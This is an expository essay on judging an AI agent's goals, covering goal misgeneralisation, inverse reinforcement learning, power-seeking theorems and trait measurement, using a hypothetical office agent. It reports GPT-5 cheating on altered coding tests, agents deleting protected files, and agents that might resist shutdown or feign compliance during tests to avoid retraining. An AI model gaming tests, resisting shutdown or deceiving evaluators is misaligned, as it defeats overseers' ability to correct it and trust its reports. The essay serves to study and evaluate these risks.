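Langosco and colleagues make their definition precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function from a list, or it is a "device" that responds to what it sees by a fixed rule. In a small grid world, they simulated an agent that walked efficiently to where its goal used to be, and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and wandered randomly elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. The definition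 also requires the reward to be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify how low, so an evaluator still has to decide what counts as a failure.

### How rare the distinguishing cases can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when an agent can score well on average while pursuing a proxy goal. The agent faces many levels, such as different mazes or errands. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than $C$. In training, a share $\alpha$ of the levels are $C$-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the $C$-distinguishing share rises to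 $\beta$.

Returns lie between 0 and 1, and regret here is the plain shortfall from the best possible return. This equals normalised regret when the best possible return is 1. Suppose training produces some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Theorem 1 says that if

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls short on the true goal there by more than $\beta C$.

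The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average shortfall in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.

For the office agent, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, so the theorem applies. If the firm moves the agent to a department where 80 per cent of errands are risky, and a deletion removes more than 0.9 of the score, the agent's average shortfall could exceed 0.72, even though its test result was excellent.

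The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but whether training will produce it depends on what the training method favours. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide rewards more often. Predicting what a given agent will learn is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates this using more than 100 ways of training an agent, each tested on over 250 unfamiliar environments.

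A perfect score doesn't show which goal an agent pursues if the test contains no cases where the possible goals call for different behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ substantially elsewhere. If a training process can produce any capable agent that is optimal in training, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal in other situations.

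Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaces the average with the worst case. Suppose an adversary sees the agent's policy and then chooses any mixture of levels. If the agent's regret on that mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in any deployment that uses levels from the same set. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. The agent's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and so is its average over any mixture.

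If 0.02 had been the office agent's worst-case regret, the agent could have deleted the files at most 2 per cent of the time on any of the ten errands, because a deletion there has a regret of 1. But the theorem limits only lost return, so an agent could delete the files more often if a deletion hardly affected its score.

The guarantee also requires that the set of levels include the distinguishing ones and that the reward be right on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that designers may well get the reward wrong in such unusual cases. If the agent can't see everything about its level, the limit on regret has to be high enough to include the regret that no single policy can avoid.

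### Training on the levels with the most regret

In practice, nobody can be certain of finding the worst level in a large environment, but developers can train the agent on levels where its regret seems high. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains why high regret is a better guide than a low score. If a developer selected levels by low score alone, the agent could spend its training on unsolvable mazes. Its regret on those mazes is low because even the best policy fails, and its regret on easy levels is low because it succeeds. Regret is highest on levels that are solvable but hard for the agent.

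Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary random sampling in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" was a proxy. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy was "go to the dish". The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0 and 100 per cent as baselines, and then tested each agent only on distinguishing levels.

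With random sampling, agents in the corner and chest games pursued the proxy until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough. Langosco and colleagues needed only 2 per cent in CoinRun, so there seems to be no standard share that prevents the problem.

The simpler of the two regret-based methods keeps a store of levels. It regularly samples new ones, estimates the agent's regret on them, and trains the agent on stored levels where the estimate is high. The more advanced method also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the corner game, every version of these methods trained agents to go to the cheese when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The advanced method did best when it used exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze with a separate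 program. This version was robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

The other versions failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough. A method that stores and replays levels can't use one it has never sampled. The small random changes didn't help, because in the main experiments they never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, the advanced method could prevent misgeneralisation even if none of the original training levels were distinguishing.

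Regret was also hard to estimate, because without a program that solves each level, a developer has to guess the best possible return. The standard guess in these experiments was the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one because it spends its time collecting keys. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0, as if it had mastered the level, although it could have opened two more. In the chest game, the advanced method did worse with these estimates than random sampling did.

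Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). The office agent's evaluator has an easier task than a developer who must find distinguishing cases automatically, because the evaluator already suspects what the proxy is.

### Working back from behaviour to aims

Could the evaluator calculate the agent's aim from its behaviour instead of guessing at proxies? Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this. It starts with an agent's policy and a description of the environment, and looks for the reward function that the agent is maximising. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, they are those that satisfy, for every action $a$,

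$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state. $P_a$ contains the transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ contains them when it follows its policy. Multiplying $R$ by the inverse matrix gives the total discounted reward from each state onwards. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the policy's action leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to.

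Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, because no action is better than any other. An office agent that archives the contracts and one that deletes them could both be maximising a reward that is 1 at every step, whatever happens. Usually many other reward functions also make the same policy optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that part of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal in any environment. The ambiguity that matters is between reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal in the observed environment but different behaviour optimal elsewhere.

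Changing the environment can remove ambiguity about which goal an agent is pursuing. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square $x$. Only $x$ may be rewarding, or a square $y$ along the way may be too. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by adding walls that change the distances to the squares. If the agent heads for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, the experimenter learns that $y$ has some value and roughly how it compares with $x$.

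If the experimenter can arrange the environment in any way, a few experiments are enough to find the agent's reward for every state. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, staying in one or moving to the other. Each experiment can test many separate pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent switches, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states, it takes about 10 experiments to find the best, another 10 to find the worst, and 7 more to place all the others to within 0.01.

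For the office agent, the best outcome might be a clear drive with the contracts intact, and the worst a full drive with the contracts gone. If the agent is indifferent between a clear drive without the contracts and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 10 per cent chance of the worst, losing the contracts lowers the outcome's value to the agent by only a tenth of the scale. The evaluator could also add a known reward for speed and increase it until the agent starts deleting files. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies tasks in which a known reward is added to a hidden one. It shows that two hidden rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every such task only if they differ by a constant, because the known reward fixes the units.

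All of this assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in human preferences, but their argument applies to any policy. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

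Three pairs of planner and reward fit every policy:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is;
- a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the same reward with its sign reversed, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because an evaluator can build all three pairs from whatever the agent does there. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help much either, because the three pairs need little more description than the policy itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also gives an explanation that is about as simple and produces the same behaviour. For example, an agent that carefully archives contracts could want them destroyed but always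 choose badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it has to specify how the agent's planning is biased. They offer mostly qualitative arguments, which I don't think settle the matter. One can also invent degenerate "laws of physics" that just list everything that happens, yet simplicity still seems useful in physics. But the reversed pair doesn't depend on this conjecture, so we still can't distinguish a reward from its opposite by simplicity alone.

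### Assumptions about how the agent chooses

An evaluator would rightly reject the idea that the agent wants the contracts destroyed and always fails. But that judgement relies on an assumption about the agent, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation alone can't supply it. With suitable assumptions, the evaluator can still infer much about the agent's goal from its behaviour.

A common assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually picks the better action and picks a worse one less often the worse it is. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. If the office agent archives the files 88 per cent of the time and deletes them 12 per cent, archiving is worth about $2\tau$ more to it, because the natural logarithm of 88/12 is about 2. A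 constant reward no longer fits this behaviour, because the agent would then choose each action half the time.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents of this kind. In a single environment, many reward functions can still lead to the same policy. But the evaluator can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

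If the assumption is wrong, the inference may be badly wrong too. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated people who had various biases. Assuming the wrong kind of rationality harmed the inference far more than the biases did. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a more distant one was beyond that range. A method that assumed noisy rationality would infer that the nearby reward couldn't be worth much less than the distant one. Similarly, an office agent that plans only a few steps ahead may delete the contracts because its planning stops before the point where the user needs them. An evaluator who assumes that the agent plans well would conclude that it places little value on the contracts.

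Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how far an agent's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They say the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these models. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls it crucial to know whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the reward.

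The evaluator rarely needs the whole reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If archiving the contracts on Friday is the best action under every goal that fits the agent's record, the office doesn't need to know which goal the agent has. If deleting them is best under some of those goals, the evaluator needs a test case that distinguishes those goals from the rest.

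### Building cases on which rival aims disagree

The evaluator should first list the aims that would explain the agent's good score. For the office agent, these might be to follow the instructions, to finish as quickly as possible, and never to delete anything. The evaluator should then find errands on which these aims would lead to different actions.

| Errand | Follow the instructions | Finish quickly | Never delete |
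|---|---|---|---|
| Protected files, archiving is quicker | Archive | Archive | Archive |
| Protected files, deleting is quicker | Archive | Delete | Archive |
| User asks for deletion, archiving is quicker | Delete | Archive | Archive |

The errand in the top row can't show which goal the agent is pursuing, however often the agent gets it right. An agent that aims only to finish quickly would fail the middle row, but one that never deletes anything would pass. The bottom row is meant to distinguish between the remaining aims, like the permeable wall in CoinRun.

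*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds cases like these for AI models that write code. The intended goal is to write code that meets a specification, and the proxy is to pass the automated tests. A correct program normally does both. *ImpossibleBench* changes the tests to contradict the specification and tells the models to put the specification first. Passing such a test means violating the specification, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats successfully.

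A flawed case can make a good agent look bad, so they checked the changed tests for SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. They kept a case only if both the original correct solution and an empty one failed its tests. They discarded 8.8 per cent of the cases in which they had altered one expected answer, and 3.4 per cent of those in which they had added a contradictory one. The office's evaluator could do something similar by writing one script that archives and another that deletes, then confirming that the logs show which script ran.

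Zhong and colleagues reported cheating rates alongside scores on the original benchmarks. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one answer had been altered. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the short programming problems from LiveCodeBench that had been altered in the same way. The original scores wouldn't have revealed any of this cheating.

The wording of the instructions also affected cheating. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. On the original problems, the wording made no statistically significant difference to performance, so an evaluator who looked only at ordinary scores would have missed its effect on cheating.

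A cheating rate therefore describes what a model does under particular instructions, so the evaluator should present each conflict in several ways. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) does this for conflicts in which a model can keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. It presents the same conflict in forms ranging from a few lines of text to a simulated inbox. The model answers with a single word, in free text or by using tools.

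A low cheating rate needs checking too. Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but only by taking away the opportunity, as blocking the office agent's delete commands did.

If the office agent deletes protected files, the evaluator should run the same errand with deletion disabled. If the agent then archives the files, it evidently could have done so the first time, so bad planning is a less likely explanation for the deletion. If it gets stuck, it may have had the goal of keeping the files but been unable to find a way to do so.

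The report should give the results for distinguishing errands their own line, with the number of cases and the aims they separate. For example, it could say, "The agent's average regret was 0.01 on 990 ordinary errands. It deleted protected files in 12 of 60 errands where deletion was quicker, and deleted files as asked in 58 of 60 errands where archiving was quicker." Someone deciding whether to let the agent clear the drive on Friday could use the 12-in-60 figure.

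## Reasoning from most possible goals to one agent

The evaluator considered three possible aims for the office agent. Some researchers instead consider every goal an agent could have and ask what most of those goals would lead it to do. The best-known argument of this kind is that capable AI agents will tend to seek power, because power is useful for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

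The office agent's 0.02 is an average over 1,000 errands that the evaluator chose and gave to the same agent. The argument about power instead averages over goals that an agent might have, and a particular agent has only one of them. The errands can be weighted by how often each kind of work comes up in the office, while the weights on possible goals reflect somebody's uncertainty or a guess about what training produces. Nobody draws an agent's goal at random from a list of all possible goals, the way an evaluator can draw another errand.

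### Why two thirds of goals favour the larger menu

Suppose the office agent finds a full drive and has two buttons. One deletes the old files (outcome A). The other opens a menu from which the agent can move them to a server (B) or to an external disk (C). Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal might draw the value of each outcome independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then best for a third of goals. Opening the menu is optimal whenever B or C is best, so it is optimal for two thirds of goals.

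*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gets the same ratio by counting goals. In its simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player either dies at once or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. One possible goal values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0. Swapping death's value with the cherry's gives a goal that favours survival, and so does swapping it with the apple's. Such swaps pair every goal that favours death with two that favour survival.

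With $n$ outcomes on the menu and one outside it, the share of goals that favour the menu is $n/(n+1)$. This share depends on how the outcomes are divided up. If the menu listed nine server folders, 90 per cent of goals would favour opening it. If the menu still had two options but the agent could choose any of nine log messages for deletion to produce, 82 per cent of goals would favour deletion. In practice, few goals would depend on which folder or log message the agent chose, so drawing a value for each one independently makes little sense. If all nine folders always had the same value, the share favouring the menu would fall from 90 per cent to one half.

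### POWER and the theorems about it

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, in which the agent moves between states and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. They define the POWER of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

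Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution over reward functions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected return from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the state after deleting the files has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw, and the menu state has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

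POWER is therefore a property of a state, given a distribution over goals and a discount factor. The menu has a POWER of 2/3 even if the agent's only goal is to delete the files. An action seeks POWER if it leads to states with more POWER, and an agent could take such an action to protect the user's contracts. The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They suggest a variant based on the best policy the agent knows.

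The theorems compare actions by the futures they make possible, where a future is a record of how often the agent visits each state. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future available after action B into one available after action A, and that the agent can reach the states in these futures only by taking A or B. Then, among all the ways to rearrange a reward function's rewards across the states, at least as many make A optimal as make B optimal. Turner and colleagues describe this as holding for "most" reward functions, although it allows a tie.

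They say these symmetries are hard to satisfy. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, they prove a more widely applicable result, which depends only on the states or cycles where the agent can end up. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually settle in many others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The same result applies to any other single state where an agent could stay. For example, if a robot could settle in several places, most reward functions also make it optimal to avoid settling in the exact centre of the room.

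Both results assume a finite number of states, an agent that sees the current state, and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. In one of their examples, the agent can go to a state from which it can reach three end states, or to one from which it can reach only two of them, but more directly. The first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second has a POWER of 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of goals because going through the first would take longer.

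### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into behaviour. Such a procedure is retargetable from A to B if rearranging the setting can turn every choice of A into a choice of B. If each setting that leads to A can be rearranged in $n$ ways that lead to B, and no two of these rearrangements give the same setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2.

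Some very simple agents are retargetable. For example, an agent might have a dial numbered 1 to 6 and choose death only when the dial is at 1. It survives at five of the six settings without maximising anything. An agent that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because no setting changes its behaviour.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms containing traps and treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored so poorly that it never learned to leave the first room. No change to the rewards could make it leave, so it wasn't retargetable in this sense. An algorithm that could explore the next three rooms would stay in the first room for the key if the key were worth more than the sword in a later room, and would leave if the values were swapped. They speculate that better training algorithms will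 generally be more retargetable, because people want to be able to train agents for many different tasks.

By this standard, the office agent is highly retargetable, since one instruction can make it keep the files and another can make it delete them. But the firm doesn't choose its instructions or its training rewards at random. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are not concerning if the AI is aligned with human interests, if its decisions aren't retargetable, or if its decisions are retargetable only over immediate actions, not final outcomes.

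### What training has to do with the count

To get from a share of goals to a prediction about a trained agent, we need to know how likely training is to produce each goal:

$$P(\text{action}) = \sum_{g} P(\text{training produces } g)\; P(\text{action} \mid g).$$

The theorems are about the second factor, what an agent would do with each goal. Counting rearrangements amounts to assuming that the first factor is the same for every rearrangement. The table uses invented probabilities for the three-outcome example to show what can happen when the first factor varies.

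| Outcome the agent values most | Equal weights | Training that rewards speed | Training that rewards care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files deleted | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Files on the server | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Files on the disk | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| **Chance that it opens the menu** | **67%** | **10%** | **98%** |

All three columns are consistent with the theorems. The prediction of two thirds would hold only if, about a third of the time, training produced an agent that values deletion most.

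On Friday's errand, keeping the contracts is better for most possible goals, which is reassuring. The office agent can delete them later if it keeps them now, but it can't restore them once they are gone. Similarly, Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot with an optimal policy would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave fewer options. However, an agent trained to finish quickly may still delete the contracts.

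Turner and colleagues recognised this gap in their original paper. They wrote that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions if we know nothing else about it. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but said designers may still find it hard to avoid ones that encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner later became much more critical of such arguments. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names both papers as examples. The essay draws on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who compare counting goals with counting the functions that a neural network could learn. Suppose a network learns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and then faces ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to answer the new questions,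 all compatible with a perfect training record, but only 11 get nine or more right. If each were equally likely, the network would have about a 1 per cent chance of doing that well. Real networks often generalise far better, because training makes some functions more likely than others.

Counting the network's parameter settings that lead to each kind of behaviour would make a better argument, since many settings can produce the same function. Turner thinks nobody understands neural networks well enough to do this reliably.

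Turner mainly disputed the claim that language models trained on text, and then lightly adjusted using human feedback, will become schemers, which pretend to share people's aims while planning to gain power. He excluded systems that people deliberately train as agents. When a commenter described very long training that rewards an AI for achieving outcomes in many environments, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea. The objection to counting applies to those systems too, but what their training rewards can still be a reason for concern.

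### Wanting power and wanting it at any cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence depends on the third claim, but the usual evidence supports the first. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nations, which may seek power without wanting to obliterate their competitors.

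Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added as options, three quarters of the possible rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one, because his values come from his upbringing and his understanding of morality rather than from random assignment.

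He also objects that the theorems lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as ones where the agent might count sheep, that it can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If this were a good prediction, developers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, as it would the nine server folders. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, which undermines the argument that it will avoid shutdown, since that argument relied on the number of states.

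I find this more convincing than Thorstad's argument from the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. Its answer shows that it could recognise an unacceptable plan when someone described it, but is weaker evidence of what a model would do as an agent under pressure to finish a task. GPT-5, for instance, often cheated on the altered coding tasks described earlier, despite its instructions.

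### Does a random goal favour power?

Even if an agent's goal is random, the agent may not favour power in the ordinary sense. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. The value the agent assigns to each possible world has the same expected level, is equally likely to be above or below that level, and is independent of the values of other worlds. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, this agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

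This is compatible with the two-thirds result because the agent in that example has a second choice. After opening the menu, it can pick the better of B and C. If opening the menu instead moved the files to the server or the disk at random, with equal chances, opening it would be better for only half of goals.

With more than two acts, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to a certain outcome, and a third leads to one of two other outcomes with equal probability. If the outcomes' values follow the same normal distribution, each certain act is best about 35 per cent of the time, and the gamble about 30 per cent. The gamble's expected value is the average of two values, which is less likely to be extreme, so the gamble is less often the best option and less often the worst.

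For sequences of choices, Gallow also finds biases towards acts that preserve the agent's desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Having more choices is different from having more power in the everyday sense, and an agent may have to give something up to gain either. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π may not want to take over the world first. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

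The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney looks for precise senses in which the claim about power is true. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in any finite sequence of choices. Their utilities are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goal and excludes complete indifference. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

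If one action leaves the agent with every lottery that another would, plus some extra ones, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the first action. In the office example, this would be true if the menu also had a delete option. An agent that most values deletion would then be indifferent between the buttons, and all others would open the menu. If indifferent agents choose at random, five sixths of agents would open it. Staying alive often meets this condition, because a living agent can usually get the result of its own destruction by doing nothing.

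A stronger result applies when an action expands the agent's options so that it can do better whatever its goal is. An agent with a randomly chosen goal is then almost certain to take that action, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to do so. Gaining more money or computing power might have roughly this effect.

But when the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set rather than the smaller set itself, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, a random agent need not be more likely to choose the larger set. Tarsney gives a counterexample with three outcomes. The first action leads to them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The third outcome has the same chance in every case, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers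 the first outcome or the second. Each action is therefore best for half of goals, although the second offers more options.

Tarsney acknowledges that real actions nearly always close off some possibilities, so an agent rarely faces a choice where one option leaves open every possibility that the other does. He also proves that no measure of power favoured by most goals can rank every pair of options. He expects his results to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would have every other agent's options as well as its own.

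These results partly answer Thorstad's first objection, because they concern what random agents choose as well as what would be useful to them. They don't show that training resembles a random draw, or how much harm an agent would accept in exchange for power. On training, Tarsney replies that if most goals favour power, developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that they have removed the tendency. He is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument, since it isn't clear whether aligning such agents will be hard.

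### Using the share of goals as a prior

A claim about most goals can still give the evaluator a prior, meaning a probability to start from before looking at evidence about the particular agent. Suppose someone who knows nothing about an agent's training gives a probability of two thirds to its having a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. They then tell it to shut down in the middle of an errand. Suppose agents with such goals comply 20 per cent of the time, and other agents 95 per cent. If the agent complies, the odds that it has such a goal fall from 2 to 1 to

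$$2 \times \frac{0.20}{0.95} \approx 0.42 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of about 30 per cent. If it also complies in a second, independent test with the same rates, the probability falls to 8 per cent. Someone who had divided up the outcomes differently and started at 90 per cent would need a third test to reach the same figure. With good tests, then, the choice of prior soon stops mattering much.

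The prior matters more when the tests are poor. If agents that want to avoid shutdown also comply during tests, perhaps because they expect developers to retrain them otherwise, compliance leaves the odds at 2 to 1. The evaluator then needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as what its training rewarded. Developers could train many agents in the same way and see how often each goal develops. The evaluator could then use a frequency among real agents instead of a count of imaginable goals, but would still have to judge whether those agents were similar enough to this one.

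For Friday's errand, the evaluator already has better evidence than the count. In the earlier sample report, the agent deleted files in 12 of 60 errands, or 20 per cent. If the evaluator treats the prior as three more errands, one with a deletion and two without, the estimate rises to 13 in 63, or 20.6 per cent.

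## Measuring what an agent tends to do separately from what it can do

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before anyone tested AI agents. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research on traits such as honesty and aggressiveness. He found that people's behaviour in one situation was a poor guide to their behaviour in another, with correlations rarely much above 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means two measurements are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly.) In studies from the 1920s, for example, children who cheated on a school test were only somewhat more likely than others to cheat at a game or steal coins.

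Mischel's book started the person-situation debate, a long argument about how much of people's behaviour their traits explain. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is too small a sample. He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days were stable.

### Stable averages and unpredictable acts

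Both findings follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose any two acts by the same person correlate at 0.2, and the scores for single acts have a variance of 1 across people. Then 0.2 of that variance comes from differences in how people generally behave, and 0.8 comes from the particular occasion. Averaging 20 acts leaves the 0.2 as it is but divides the 0.8 by 20, so the averages have a variance of 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. Two separate 20-act averages therefore correlate at

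$$\frac{0.2}{0.24} \approx 0.83.$$

A single further act still has a variance of 1, so its correlation with a 20-act average is only

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.24 \times 1}} \approx 0.41.$$

| Acts in the average | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

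If the scores follow a normal distribution, someone in the top half on their first 20 acts has an 81 per cent chance of being in the top half on their next 20, but only a 63 per cent chance on the next act alone. Observing more earlier acts barely raises the chance for a single act.

These correlations describe differences between people. For AI, the closest equivalent is a firm choosing among many office agents. The firm could use the agents' averages to pick one that will delete few protected files over a year, but those averages would be a weak guide to which agents will delete the contracts on Friday.

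Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that much of the variation in a person's behavior between occasions is stable. At a summer camp, some children reliably became aggressive when other children teased them but not when adults scolded them, and others did the reverse. Children from the two groups could have the same average level of aggression. Mischel and Shoda called these patterns if-then profiles because they describe what a person does if a certain kind of situation comes up.

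Suppose 0.5 of the 0.8 comes from how each person responds to a particular kind of situation, and only 0.3 is chance. Two acts in the same kind of situation then correlate at 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. An average of 20 such acts correlates with one further act of the same kind at $0.7/\sqrt{0.715}$, or about 0.83. An evaluator who tests people in the kind of situation where the act will occur can therefore predict that single act about as well as a general average predicts another general average.

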